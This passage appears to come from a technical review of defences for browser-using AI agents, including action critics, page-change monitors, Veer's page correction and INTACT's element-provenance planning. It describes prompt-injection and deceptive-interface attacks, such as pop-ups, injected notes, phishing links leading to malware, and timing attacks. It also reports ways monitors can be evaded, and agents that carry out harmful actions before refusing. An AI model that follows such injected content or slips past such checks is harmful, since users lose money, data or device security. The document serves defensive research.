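| SafePred, which predicts consequences | 28.4% | 86.4% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 58.1% | 38.7% |
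| VIGIL, a general safety defence | 15.9% | 71.6% | 59.1% | 9.5% | 10.2% | 5.4% |
| Veer | 4.5% | 86.4% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 41.0% | 41.0% |

A defence can look safe because agents using it get little done. On WebDecept, VIGIL prevented most unwanted outcomes, but agents using it completed only a tenth of the tasks. Veer prevented nearly all unwanted outcomes, and agents using it completed 41.0% of the tasks, somewhat fewer than agents with no defence. Part of that shortfall may be unavoidable, because the benchmark specifies no safe way to finish in 90 of the 315 configurations.

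Yang and colleagues designed Veer themselves, so independent tests could give less favourable results. Some of the outcomes they count are probably wrong choices by the agent rather than side effects of right ones. Veer also has to infer the state from what the browser shows. It can remove a warranty that appears in the cart, but it cannot correct a billing change that the page never displays.

Program code can also treat an approved action as a finished one. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) examines Skyvern, a web-browsing agent, and finds a helper function that performs an action and immediately returns a result marked as completed, without looking at the page again or verifying the outcome. If an action check has approved a click in such a system, this result gives the agent no reason to look for the click's other effects.

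### The case for checking actions

Despite these gaps, action checks have the advantage of happening before the agent acts. Nobody can recall a sent email, and a shop may refuse to cancel an order, so a safeguard that prevents a harmful click is more useful than one that reports the damage afterward.

The best evidence that checks on proposed actions work comes from *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Its guard, DeAction, checks each action in two stages. A quick check approves actions that are clearly normal steps in the task. Anything else goes to a longer analysis, which looks for injected instructions, interprets the action, predicts its outcome and compares that outcome with the user's goal. If DeAction rejects an action, it explains why, and the agent can propose another.

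Ning and colleagues tested DeAction on 2,264 actions that people had labelled as aligned or misaligned with the user's request. Running on GPT-5.1 Thinking, DeAction caught 76.8% of the misaligned actions, and 89.9% of the actions it flagged were misaligned. In live tests with injected instructions, it reduced the attack success rate by more than 90%, and agents did as well or better on ordinary tasks. These are strong results for actions that are wrong in themselves.

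It is weaker evidence about side effects. Ning and colleagues require an aligned action to have no unauthorized or undesired consequences, but DeAction has to decide "without access to actual consequences", so it can only predict them. It makes this prediction in its second stage, and only if a quick first check doesn't approve the action. Clicking "Download invoice" is an ordinary step for an agent that needs an invoice, so the quick check would probably approve it and DeAction would skip the prediction.

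Action checks are also easy to deploy because they need no cooperation from websites. Wu and colleagues added Supervisor to five agents without changing how those agents reason, and a browser maker can build a check into its own product. A method that relied on sites to describe their buttons would protect users only on the sites that did so.

The third advantage is resistance to prompt injection. Chrome's critic does not read the page, so an attacker cannot use text on the page to instruct it directly. An attacker can still try to influence the critic through the main model, which reads the page and proposes the actions. But this is considerably harder, because the main model must then propose an action that the critic will approve without having read the injected text.

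This protection also hides evidence of side effects, because that evidence is in the page content, where an attacker's instructions can also appear. The page content includes the line in the cart that lists a warranty, the small print about a subscription and the address behind a link. A critic that receives only "click 'Place order'" gets the same description whether or not the warranty is in the cart. Withholding the page makes the view *v*(*s*) smaller, so more states with different effects look the same.

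Ordinary code could ease this trade-off by extracting a few facts and passing them to the critic in fixed fields. These could include the number of items in the cart, the total price and the origin of a link's destination. A number leaves an attacker little room for instructions. Parker rules out only unfiltered web content, so Chrome may already do something like this. This approach would help with the warranty, but it could not supply facts missing from the page.

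### The invoice click under each check

Suppose the "Download invoice" button's HTML contains little more than its label, and a script elsewhere on the page determines what happens when the agent clicks it. The verdicts below are predictions, because nobody has run these checks on the example.

| Check | Evidence it receives | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Guard trained on WebGuard | Billing page, description of the button, address on shop.example | SAFE, or perhaps LOW |
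| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | The user's goal and metadata about the click | Approve, because the click serves the goal |
| Edge's relevance check | A site that clearly relates to the task | Continue without asking |
| Supervisor's click classifier | The button's HTML and nearby text | "Download", which the task permits |

All four checks allow a click that downloads an unrequested program (*e*₅) and changes a billing preference (*e*₆), although each verdict is reasonable on the evidence. The classifier's label, "download", is correct, but it fits the program as well as the invoice, so permission to download covers both files.

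Some of the surrounding safeguards can still intervene after the click. When the page sends the browser to track.example, Chrome's critic should vet the new origin, but if it rejects that origin, the user loses the invoice too. Edge's block on downloads would stop both the unwanted program and the invoice.

The preference change is harder to catch. The request stays within shop.example, saves no file and may leave the page looking the same. Under Zheng and colleagues' definitions, a click that changes a preference deserves at least LOW, and HIGH if the change has financial consequences. If the user had set the guard to pause at LOW, it would therefore have asked them about the click had the change been visible to it.

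That question would be of little use unless it mentioned the change. If the browser shows only "Allow the agent to click 'Download invoice'?", the user has no more evidence than the guard had and will sensibly say yes.

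## Effects that depend on when and in what state an approved click happens

Web pages keep running while an agent thinks, a guard model checks its proposal and a user decides whether to approve it. If the user takes two minutes to answer "Allow the agent to click 'Download invoice'?", the page may have changed by the time they approve the click. Even on an unchanged page, a click can have an extra effect because an option was already selected. Any page the click opens also becomes part of what the agent reads next.

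### Before the click: changes to the page

A program has a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) vulnerability if it checks something and later acts as though nothing could have changed in between. In a classic case, a program checks that a user may write to a file with a certain name, then opens the file by that name. If an attacker makes the name refer to another file between the two steps, the program writes to a file that it never checked. The two main remedies are to hold on to the file itself instead of its name, or to check and open the file in one indivisible ("atomic") operation.

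For a browser agent, the check is the model's reading of the page and the use is the click. *Atomicity for Agents* reports that one step of model reasoning typically takes 5 to 15 seconds. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured the gap between screenshot and click on ten desktop tasks and found a mean of 6.5 seconds and a range of 3.2 to 13.2. Browsers have no general way to freeze a page for that long, so its timers, scripts and advertisements can keep changing it.

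*Atomicity for Agents* defines the vulnerability in terms of the action's target. Let *s* be the state when the agent observes the page and *s*′ the state when the harness carries out action *a*. Bind(*a*, *s*) is the element or value that *a* refers to in state *s*. The vulnerability occurs when

*s* ≠ *s*′ and Bind(*a*, *s*) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*′).

For example, a click at a fixed screen position may land on "Continue reading" in *s* but on a "Subscribe now" button in *s*′, because the button has since appeared on top of "Continue reading".

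A click can also gain new effects while its target stays the same, for instance if a script attaches another function to the button. For side effects, it is therefore more useful to check whether *E*(*a*, *s*′) differs from *E*(*a*, *s*) than whether the target has changed. This check covers more cases, but it is harder because software can compare two buttons more easily than two sets of future effects.

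*Atomicity for Agents* tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites, with three kinds of change:

- **Layout changes.** An overlay covers a link, a carousel moves to the next advertisement, or a late-loading advertisement pushes a product out of its place.
- **Value changes.** The button stays where it is, but the price, stock level or highest bid changes. In one case, the user wants a plane ticket only if it costs $600 or less, and the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has looked.
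- **Expiring steps.** A one-time password or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out, expires before the agent submits it.

Seven of the ten agents failed all 14 cases. The other three, Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser Use, withstood the five layout changes but failed the remaining nine cases. These three select a button by its place in the page's structure, not by its screen position, so the click follows the button if it moves and usually fails if it disappears. Midscene also reads the page's structure but clicks by screen position, and it failed the layout cases. Selecting the right element does not help if the price charged by the "Buy" button has changed.

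The failures differ in seriousness. In two of the five real-website cases, the agent reported a share price or Bitcoin price that was a few seconds out of date. The constructed pages change on a fixed schedule, so the results show what agents do when a page changes at a bad moment, not how often this happens in ordinary browsing. The test also ends at the wrong click, so it does not measure the damage that follows.

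### Comparing the page just before the click

The defence in *Atomicity for Agents* compares the page's structure and layout with what the agent observed:

1. **Start monitoring.** When the harness captures the page for the model, it attaches two monitors that browsers provide. `MutationObserver` records added or removed elements, changed text and changes to selected attributes, such as a link's destination. `ResizeObserver` records changes in the size of visible elements.
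2. **Choose the action.** The monitors keep recording while the model works.
3. **Check the records.** Immediately before the click, the harness looks for recorded changes. If there are none, it clicks. Otherwise it cancels the click and alerts the user.

The test used a sample agent from OpenAI and ran each of the 14 cases ten times, counting a case as a failure if any run went wrong. All 14 cases failed without the defence, and none failed with it. A line in the agent's instructions telling it to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference. The defence added less than 0.05 seconds to each step and left about 0.13 seconds between the final check and the click.

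An attacker could still try to change the page during those 0.13 seconds. If the agent's planning time is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of length *L*, and the remaining window has length *w* < *L*, an attacker who chooses a time in advance succeeds with a probability of at most *w*/*L*. For planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, this limit is 0.13/5, or 2.6%. In tests, the attack succeeded less often than that, in 2 of 1,000 trials when the page always changed after 13 seconds and in 3 of 1,000 when it changed at a random time between 10 and 15 seconds.

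These rates apply to an attacker who has to guess when the click will happen. A script on the page can react when the mouse reaches a button or when the mouse button goes down, and both can happen after the final check. The low rates are therefore good evidence about advertisements and other changes that run on timers, but little evidence about scripts that react to the mouse.

The monitors also miss some changes that don't require precise timing. A script can tick a box without altering the box's HTML, or attach a new function to a button without altering the page's structure. The monitors cover embedded pages from the same origin, but not those from other origins, where many advertisements run. They also can't detect a price change that happens on the server but doesn't appear on the page.

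False alarms are probably the larger problem in everyday use. Many pages change constantly for harmless reasons, and *Atomicity for Agents* acknowledges that this can cause unnecessary pauses. If a page updates a price every few seconds and the model takes ten seconds to decide, the harness might cancel every click. The drop from 14 failures to none does not measure this problem, because a cancelled click avoids the failure even if the agent never finishes the task.

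*Atomicity for Agents* proposes two features that browser makers could add. One is a command that briefly freezes part of a page while the browser carries out an action. The other lets the harness send a click with conditions, such as the button's identity and position, so that the browser clicks only if they still hold. Either feature could close the remaining window between the harness's check and the click. Conditions could also reduce false alarms, because a harness could ignore changes unrelated to the click. But neither feature would show what the button's script does.

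Agents that work from screenshots could compare screenshots instead. Xu tested a defence that takes a new screenshot before each click and compares it with the earlier one, first around the target and then across the rest of the screen. It also checks for new windows. In tests with Claude Opus 4.6, the defence took less than 0.1 seconds and cancelled the click in all 180 trials in which another window or a false notification appeared.

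The defence cancelled only 1 of 45 clicks intercepted by a transparent element, because the screenshots before and after looked identical. An unrelated animation caused the one cancellation. With no defence, these clicks sent a form to the attacker's address in at least 91% of trials for each of three models. Xu's attacker can already run code on the user's computer, which an ordinary website cannot do, but a website can make invisible changes to its own pages.

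Monitors inside the page have the opposite weakness, since they cannot detect a window that another program opens on top of the browser. An agent that controls the whole desktop would need both kinds of comparison. The screenshot defence raised no false alarms in 30 harmless trials, but it cancels a click when more than 0.2% of the pixels outside the target area change noticeably. A video or animated advertisement would probably exceed that limit on many ordinary pages.

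A harness should compare the page after any slower check, whichever comparison it uses. If it compares the page first and then waits for a guard model or the user, the page could change again during the wait. Xu estimates that asking a language model to check again would add about five seconds.

### During the click: options that are already selected

A comparison of two moments finds nothing wrong if the page loaded with a subscription box already ticked. Veer, the system from Yang and colleagues that corrects a page before the agent acts, handles such cases in six steps:

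1. **Record what the user authorised.** A model extracts the permitted outcomes and limits from the user's request. Each entry must quote the request, and Veer discards entries that it cannot support this way. A web page can help identify which laptop the user means, but it cannot add permissions.
2. **Judge the likely consequence.** Before the agent acts, a model predicts what the proposed action would commit the user to, including the effect of leaving a ticked box alone. It uses the current page and relevant facts from earlier pages. Veer then classifies the consequence as authorised, unauthorised or uncertain. In uncertain cases it looks for more evidence, and it does not release the action if the uncertainty remains.
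3. **Set an objective.** For an unauthorised consequence, Veer specifies which part of the page's state causes it, what that state should be instead and what must stay as it is, such as the product in the cart.
4. **Plan the correction.** Veer plans all the steps before changing anything, because experimenting on a live page could change the user's account. A plan might turn off data sharing and activity tracking, then save the settings only after both changes have worked.
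5. **Change the state and verify it.** Veer finds each control on the current page, operates it and checks the result. If the result differs from the plan, Veer makes a new plan for the same objective.
6. **Let the agent continue.** Once the page meets the objective, the agent resumes its task from the corrected page.

In one run, the user wanted a laptop's description and the agent proposed accepting cookies. Veer opened the cookie options, then checked the result and found that it had not yet declined the cookies. It made a new plan and declined them, and the agent then copied the description. Without the check, Veer would have treated the click on "options" as a refusal.

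Yang and colleagues tested Veer on TrickyArena, which has simulated shopping, news, music and health sites, and on WebDecept, which puts 45 shopping tasks through seven deceptive scenarios each. In the main tests, GPT-5.6-Luna ran both the agent and Veer. Neither received the labels that identified the deceptive elements. The WebDecept results by scenario show which kinds of deception caused the trouble:

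| WebDecept scenario | Unwanted outcomes without a defence | Unwanted outcomes with Veer |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups and banners (four scenarios) | 3 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Donation added to the cart | 37 of 45 | 0 of 45 |
| False route in place of the intended next step | 39 of 45 | 1 of 45 |
| Cart price changes before purchase | 39 of 45 | 0 of 45 |

Pop-ups and banners rarely misled the unprotected agent, but it usually went ahead despite an added donation or a changed price. The donation is the same kind of problem as the unrequested warranty. The price change resembles the plane ticket case, except that here the new price is in the cart before the agent commits to the purchase.

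Veer's success means different things in different rows. It can remove a donation and let the purchase continue. Only the 90 configurations with false routes or changed prices have no defined safe way to finish. Veer completed none of these, preventing harm by stopping the purchase. On the other 225 configurations, it completed 57.3% of the tasks, all without an unwanted outcome. The unprotected agent completed 50.2%, but only 40.0% without an unwanted outcome.

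Sites with several deceptive elements were harder to handle. On 68 TrickyArena configurations with two to four such elements each, Veer reduced the rate of unwanted outcomes from 54.4% without a defence to 14.7%, and raised the share of tasks completed without an unwanted outcome from 38.2% to 67.6%.

Yang and colleagues also tested a version of Veer that blocked the agent's action instead of correcting the page. On the 88 TrickyArena configurations with one deceptive element each, this version completed 50.0% without an unwanted outcome, compared with 85.2% for the full version. Both versions predicted consequences in the same way, so this is good evidence that correcting the page matters. A version that could make only one corrective click before returning control reached 61.4%. There is less evidence on longer corrections. Veer carried out 24 correction plans across 21 runs, and 17 of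 the plans had one step while 7 had four.

Veer needs both visible evidence of a problem and a control on the page that can fix it. If small print shows that every order includes a subscription but the shop offers no way to decline it, Veer can only withhold the click. Veer can also fail when the evidence is visible. In a TrickyArena news scenario called "Confusion", the unwanted outcome occurred in all three runs with Veer, as it did with every other defence in the comparison.

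Veer's corrections are also clicks, so they can have side effects too. A "Decline" button might refuse cookies and also send data elsewhere. Veer would verify the refusal but could easily miss the transfer. The price or the layout may also change during Veer's model calls. A harness that combined Veer with the page comparison would need to restart the monitors when Veer finishes its correction and check them again just before the agent's next click.

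### After the click: the new page becomes input

A pop-up or redirected page can influence the agent's later choices even if it is harmless by itself. The harness includes the page in the next observation, and the model may treat it as part of the task because it appeared right after a sensible click. Any instructions on the page then reach the model through a side effect that nobody approved. *Atomicity for Agents* mentions that an attacker may prefer to use a misdirected click to show the agent more of the attacker's content instead of causing immediate damage.

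Early research on pop-ups focused on whether agents would click them. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) added clickable images to the screenshots that agents received, and called these images pop-ups although no new windows opened. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 50 desktop tasks and 72 web tasks. On average, agents clicked the image in 86% of the steps where one appeared, and the task success rate fell by 47%. Telling the agents to ignore pop-ups, or labelling the images as advertisements, reduced the click rate by at most a quarter.

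These figures are for attackers who know what the user asked for. When the image relied on a guess at the request based on the screen's contents, GPT-4o's click rate on the web tasks fell from 62.1% to 8.0%. Some desktop agents remained much more vulnerable. GPT-4-Turbo, working from screenshots alone, still clicked in 53.9% of steps.

The harness in these tests ignored each click on a pop-up, so no page opened and no file arrived. The study measured how easily an image could attract a click, but not how the resulting page would affect the agent. Zhang and colleagues note that the drop in task success therefore understates the likely harm. The 86% figure is also a poor guide to current agents. In WebDecept's two pop-up scenarios, the unprotected agent produced an unwanted outcome in 2 of 90 runs. The tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the newer result suggests that an obvious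 pop-up is now less of a problem than an extra item in the cart.

Text from one click can stay with an agent for many steps. *WebTrap* (2026), a study of attacks that take over browser agents mid-task, includes for comparison an older type of attack that puts the injected text in a link's address. Once the agent clicks the link, the text remains at the end of the page's address and appears in every later observation. Checking only the first page after the click would not remove it.

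Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a broader test in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*. They built simulated versions of more than 50 services and an automated attacker that searches for ways to make agents cause harm. Programs called judges then check the resulting state of the simulated service, such as whether a payment went through. This test suits side effects better than a record of clicks does, because it counts a harmful change even if the action looks innocent in the agent's log.

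Some attacks in this family first send the agent to another site. Chen and colleagues describe links in public reviews or comments that promise more information but lead to phishing pages. In another example, a Slack message contains a link, and a second message, apparently from a colleague, makes the request look genuine. The agent opens the link in a browser and downloads an attachment, and malware then runs on the user's Mac. An action check that examined only the first click would have to judge a link that seems to come from the user's workplace.

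Chen and colleagues tested eight combinations of agent software and model. In the browser domain, third-party attacks succeeded 4.5% of the time against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and 62.2% of the time against Google's Agent Development Kit with Gemini 3 Pro. The other six combinations ranged from 17.5% to 42.9%. These rates cover all third-party attacks in that domain, so they do not show how often a visit to another site was decisive. Because the attacks had already succeeded against an agent running GPT-5.1, the rates measure how well successful attacks transfer to other agents, not how often agents encounter problems on the ordinary web.

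In the wider tests, agents built with OpenAI's and Google's kits frequently carried out a harmful action and only then refused to do it. Chen and colleagues think this probably happens because the agents issue several tool commands in one batch. In a browser, a second click would then go ahead before the model had observed what the first one opened. A harness can avoid this by taking a new observation after every click that might open a page or change an account, though this slows the agent somewhat.

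A harness can also check the outcome before the agent continues. *Atomicity for Agents* suggests, but does not test, asking a language model whether the new page is consistent with the user's goal and the purpose of the click. If it isn't, the agent plans again from the new state. This could catch a wrong page early, but it requires another observation and model call at every step, and the model may judge the same outcome differently on different runs. The checking model also has to read the new page, where an attacker can place instructions for it.

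Ordinary code can do part of this without reading the page. The harness can record which click opened each tab, keep the agent on its original tab and withhold the contents of unexpected tabs from the model until a check has approved them. This cannot undo the visit, and it would interrupt tasks in which the user needs the new tab, such as a login window. Withholding a page is harder when a redirect loads it in the same tab, because the old page is gone. Data labels are a more general way to mark text from such pages as untrusted.

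### The invoice task at each moment

Varying the invoice example can separate the three moments. Suppose the shop offers a switch to monthly billing, which the user has not requested. The table gives each defence's likely response, based on how the defence works. Nobody has tested these defences on the example.

| Situation | Page-structure monitors | Screenshot comparison | Veer | Model check of the outcome |
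|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the click:** a late-loading panel covers "Download invoice" with a button for monthly billing | Cancel the click | Cancel the click | Correct or withhold the click if its latest view includes the panel | Act only after the click, if the new page mentions the change |
| **During the click:** a visible box for monthly billing was ticked from the start, and the download button submits it | Allow the click, because nothing changed | Allow the click, because nothing changed | Untick the box, verify the result, then let the agent click | Act only after the click, if the new page mentions the change |
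| **During the click:** the button's script changes the billing preference without showing it | Allow the click | Allow the click | Allow the click for lack of evidence | Probably find nothing wrong |
| **After the click:** the tab on offers.example enters the next observation | Treat the new page as the starting point for the next comparison | Treat the new screen as the starting point for the next comparison | Compare the agent's next action with the request for an invoice | Perhaps flag the tab as unrelated to the task |

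In the original example, the script with the hidden billing change was on the page from the beginning, so all four defences would probably miss *e*₆. The evidence is in the request to shop.example, which none of the defences inspects.

Veer and the outcome check can examine the tab on offers.example, but only after the site has received the visit. If the page tells the agent to run the downloaded program, Veer should classify that action as unauthorised, because the user asked only for an invoice. Its tests used deceptive interfaces rather than pages that try to instruct the model directly, however, so its classification may be less reliable here. The program, *e*₅, may already be on the disk by the time Veer checks the action, but the harness can still delete the file if its log includes downloads from the new tab.

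## Predicting effects from the page element before acting

A browser already has much of the information needed to predict what a click can do. A link can load another page and a submit button can send a form, but a plain paragraph can do neither. These limits come from the element's type and attributes, and its text cannot change them. The text can still cause harm if it persuades an agent to click something else. Iqbal therefore argues that a harness should limit each action by what the element is and who put it on the page, regardless of its text.

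Iqbal's system, INTACT, runs on an unmodified Chromium browser and builds a record for every element in a structure called GENTREE. Ordinary code fills in the records without a language model, so an attacker cannot change a label by writing persuasive text.

### Interactions and effects

Each GENTREE record has three main parts:

- **Description:** the element's tag, attributes, text and place in the page, along with its name and role in the accessibility tree.
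- **Provenance:** the script that created the element, if any, and the parties that later changed its attributes or text or attached functions to it.
- **Capabilities:** what an agent can do to the element and what the browser may do in response.

The records also cover elements that the accessibility tree omits, such as hidden form fields. A check using GENTREE could therefore find a hidden newsletter subscription before the agent clicked "Place order".

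Iqbal divides capabilities into ten interactions and thirteen effects. An interaction is something the agent does, such as clicking, typing, hovering or uploading a file. An effect is something the browser may do as a result, and GENTREE sorts effects by whether software can undo them:

| Class | Effects | Can software undo them? |
|---|---|---|
| Local change | CHOOSE (select an option), DOM-MUTATE (change page elements), APPLY-STYLE, STORAGE-WRITE (save data in the browser) | Yes, if it has a sufficient record of the earlier state |
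| External effect | SEND-REQUEST, FETCH (load a resource), EXTERNAL-HANDLER (hand over to something outside the browser) | No, because the recipient already has the message |
| Undetermined | SUBMIT, NAVIGATE, NAVIGATE-FRAME (load a document in a frame), RENDER-FRAME (show an embedded document), EXECUTE (run a script), POST-MESSAGE (send a message to another window or frame) | It depends on what happens |

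SUBMIT is undetermined because submitting a form might send data to a server or just close a dialog. If an action has effects in several classes, the external class takes precedence, followed by the undetermined class. An ordinary link that can send a request therefore counts as external.

GENTREE has no separate effect labels for downloads or new windows, and its POPUP label marks an interaction rather than an effect. A harness could check the record for a `download` attribute or a `target` of `_blank`, but it would miss downloads and windows triggered by a script or a server's response.

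INTACT assigns the labels with 76 rules based on an element's tag and attributes. It then applies 14 composition rules, which adjust the labels based on the surrounding elements, the element's computed style and its ARIA attributes, which describe its role to screen readers. For example, an agent can click the words in a link because it can click the link, but it cannot interact with a disabled button. The surroundings can also change the class of an effect. Typing in a field on the site's own page is a local change, but typing in another company's embedded frame is external because that company can read the text immediately.

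The classes are rather coarse in practice. In INTACT's plans for ordinary tasks, 48.1% of steps were classed as external, 45.0% as undetermined (including steps that only read text) and 6.9% as local. A rule that stopped every external effect would block most useful browsing, so INTACT also uses provenance.

### Tracing who wrote each element

The first party is the site the user is visiting, and a third party is any other company whose content or scripts the page loads. Browsers separate the two well when a third party's content sits in its own frame. But if a third party's script adds a button to the main page, the browser treats the button as the site's own. One record from Iqbal's crawl describes a "Buy Now" button that an advertiser's script had created in a site's own document.

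INTACT traces authorship as follows:

1. **Install the monitor.** Before the page loads, the harness registers a script that runs in every frame ahead of the page's own scripts. It wraps the browser functions that create, insert and change elements or attach functions to them.
2. **Identify the caller.** When a script calls one of these functions, the wrapper reads the list of running functions to find the script's address. INTACT then compares the script's registrable domain, such as example.com, with that of the page.
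3. **Follow indirect code.** A script can generate more code that has no address of its own. INTACT gives this code an artificial address that leads back to the script that made it.
4. **Mark the element.** The wrapper adds a number to each affected element. Once the page settles, INTACT uses these numbers to join the log with the browser's other information about the page.
5. **Mark untrusted content.** INTACT treats everything in a third-party frame as untrusted, along with every element that a third-party script created or modified. If it cannot identify the script behind a change, it treats that change as untrusted too.

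The method was correct on all 24 test cases that Iqbal constructed. On real pages, it could not attribute 1.58% of the elements that scripts created or modified.

Iqbal crawled the landing pages of popular websites in September 2026 and analysed 1,270 of them to measure how much ordinary attribution misses. Ordinary attribution doesn't use the script log, so it can assign an element to a third party only if the element is in a third-party frame or loads something from a third party. It attributed an average of 10.0% of a page's elements to third parties, compared with 22.7% for GENTREE. Across all the pages, ordinary attribution missed 58.7% of third-party elements.

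| Capability | Third-party elements | Missed by ordinary attribution | Pages with a missed element |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigate | 176,996 | 75.6% | 65.0% |
| Submit a form | 1,659 | 92.2% | 27.6% |
| Accept typed text | 1,393 | 90.3% | 41.4% |
| Fetch a resource | 158,704 | 9.9% | 68.3% |

The last row is much lower because ordinary attribution already uses where resources come from. It identifies an advertiser's image but often misses the advertiser's link or form. Links and forms matter more to an agent that clicks and types.

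A missed element is not necessarily dangerous. GENTREE counts a site's own button as third-party if an outside script has changed it, even for harmless visitor measurement. It also counts a company's second domain, such as Vrbo's travel-assets.com, as a third party. The 58.7% therefore measures how often ordinary attribution gets authorship wrong by GENTREE's definition, and gives little indication of how often attackers are involved. Landing pages may also contain more advertising than the account pages where an agent can do the most damage.

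GENTREE can also fail to identify untrusted content. INTACT trusts whatever the first party's server and scripts deliver, so it would treat the malicious GitHub issue described earlier as GitHub's content. Similarly, if a shop's script fetches and displays a partner's text, that text appears to be the shop's own. Two other defences, Untrusted Content Masking and Prismata, try to mark such text with labels from site owners or a language model.

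### Planning one element at a time

Provenance doesn't stop an injected note from influencing the model. A conventional planner reads the whole page in one call, so a note in one place can lead it to click a button somewhere else. INTACT makes a separate model call for each element it considers:

1. Program code splits the page into chunks of about 1,500 characters, and the model picks the chunk where it can best do the task.
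2. For each element in that chunk, the model receives the user's request, that element's own markup and a short log of earlier steps. The log contains no text from other elements.
3. The model decides whether the task needs the element and, if so, whether to click it, type in it or select an option.
4. The harness carries out the step only if GENTREE lists that interaction for the element. It asks the user before any step on a third-party element.

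For example, when the user wants to search Sam's Club for paper towels, the log records that the agent typed in a field of the same form two elements earlier. The model can then recognise the search button without reading the rest of the page. If an injected note contains an instruction to click a different button, the model can at most propose a click on the note itself, and the harness rejects that click because the CLICK action isn't available for plain text.

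Iqbal tested this design on 1,091 pages, each with one injected attack. The model, GPT-6-Luna, was told to obey injected text even when it conflicted with the user's task, so the test measured what happens once the model follows an attacker's instructions. The conventional planner used the same model.

| Attack | Number of pages | Conventional planner followed it | Got through INTACT's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
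| A note asks the agent to click another element | 545 | 404 | 8 |
| A form asks the agent to copy page text into the attacker's field | 546 | 393 | 132 |
| **Total** | **1,091** | **797 (73.1%)** | **140 (12.8%)** |

The steps counted in the conventional planner's total would go ahead, whereas those in INTACT's total would at most reach the user as approval requests. The conventional planner's total is probably a little low. When Iqbal reran 20 of the attacks the planner had not followed, it followed 18 in at least one of two further runs.

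Separating the elements almost eliminated attacks that redirect the agent to another element, but it was less effective when the attacker's own element lured the agent. In 101 of the 132 cases that got through, INTACT's planner proposed clicking the attacker's "Continue" button, which looked like the next step of an ordinary form. INTACT's planner never copied the requested text into the attacker's field, because the call that judged the field never received that text. The conventional planner copied it in 345 cases.

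This is strong evidence that the design keeps injected text from determining the agent's primary action, but Iqbal did not test for side effects. The evaluation compared plans without carrying them out, and it would not have counted a correct click with an unwanted effect as a failure.

### Lost functionality and planning time

Iqbal puts the loss of functionality at 3.7%, the share of the 1,091 tasks for which a language model judged only the conventional plan appropriate. But the model could not reach a verdict on about a third of each planner's plans. Among the 611 tasks where it reached a verdict on both plans, it judged only the conventional plan appropriate on 40, or 6.5%. Overall, it rated 10% of INTACT's plans inappropriate, compared with 4.9% of the conventional planner's.

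The true loss could be higher, since nobody tested whether the plans completed their tasks. INTACT's planner cannot compare values across elements, which would make it hard to find the cheapest of several flights. But INTACT left out most of the conventional planner's missing steps for simpler reasons. About half of the missing steps were on elements outside the chunk INTACT had chosen, and over a quarter were answers to cookie or consent dialogs.

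INTACT took a median of 83.2 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner, because it made 55 model calls instead of one. It cost only $0.0045 per task, about twice as much as the conventional planner. Iqbal estimates that running more of the calls in parallel would reduce the planning time to 12.5 seconds, but has not implemented this.

The delay also gives the page more time to change, so a harness would still need to check for changes just before clicking, as the monitors in *Atomicity for Agents* do.

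### What the labels leave out

NAVIGATE means that a click may load another page. The record may include the link's address, but it does not show where a later redirect ends. SEND-REQUEST does not distinguish a request that fetches an invoice from one that changes a billing plan. Iqbal uses a separate layer for judgments such as whether a request is a purchase.

The labels also leave out the state of the rest of the page. In the warranty case from Yang and colleagues, the "Checkout" button would have the same labels whether or not the warranty was in the cart.

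INTACT gives custom elements, whose behaviour comes from scripts, no interactions unless an ARIA role declares one. That prevents some unpredictable clicks, but the agent may be unable to use a site whose buttons are custom elements without such a role. INTACT's monitor also doesn't yet cover shadow roots, which are parts of a page that a component keeps separate from the main DOM. The monitor runs alongside the page's scripts with the same privileges, so a hostile script could tamper with it. Iqbal suggests moving it into the browser.

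Redirects and pop-ups expose a more basic limit of INTACT, which defines the first party by the page currently open. If a click leads to an attacker's site, the attacker becomes the first party, and INTACT would treat the attacker's buttons as the site's own and click them without asking. Iqbal excludes attackers who control the first party and attacks that span several pages. A harness therefore needs to check separately where the browser has gone before it relies on INTACT's labels for the new page.

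### Asking a model to predict the effects

A language model could fill some of these gaps because it can infer from the wording that "Confirm new plan" probably changes a subscription. *SafePred* (2026) uses a model to predict both immediate and later consequences of an action. The paper reports that open models without extra training often mistake reasonable exploration for high risk.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with four agent models on digital workflows and simulated household tasks. When a prediction of harm could block an action, safety scores on the digital workflows rose by 2.7 to 10.1 points out of 100. But the agents used about 6.3 times as many tokens, and task completion fell for three of the four models. When the predictions were only advice, two models became less safe. On the household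 tasks, even blocking did not improve safety consistently.

In separate tests, predictions became less reliable for later steps. When Zhao and colleagues replaced one model's predictions with irrelevant text, its safety score rose by another 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. This suggests that some of the safety gain comes from interrupting the agent, whether or not the prediction is right.

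Fixed rules are therefore better for establishing facts where they can, such as whether a button belongs to a form or who created it. They take little compute and give the same answer each time. A model is more useful for guessing what a request means, though its guess should not override a fact in the record.

### Labelling the invoice button

The predictions for "Download invoice" depend on how the shop built it. A link, a form button and a scripted button can look identical to the user, but they give GENTREE different evidence.

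According to WHATWG's *Links*, part of the HTML standard, a link's `download` attribute can suggest a name for the saved file, but the server's headers can override it. A link can also have a `ping` attribute, which lists addresses that the browser notifies in the background when someone follows the link. If the shop used `ping` to report visits to track.example, a harness could find that address before the click. The example uses a redirect instead, which a harness could detect from the link only if the link's own address is on track.example.

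A button inside a form submits the form unless the page specifies another type, as MDN's *&lt;button&gt;* explains. A `formtarget` attribute on the button can make the response open in a new tab. GENTREE would label the button SUBMIT, and its other records would include any hidden form field that selects monthly billing.

A button with `type="button"` does nothing by default, so what it does when clicked depends on the functions that scripts attach to it. The advertiser's "Buy Now" button had this type, but all the effects in its record came from the link around it. A similar button with no link around it would probably have CLICK but no effect labels.

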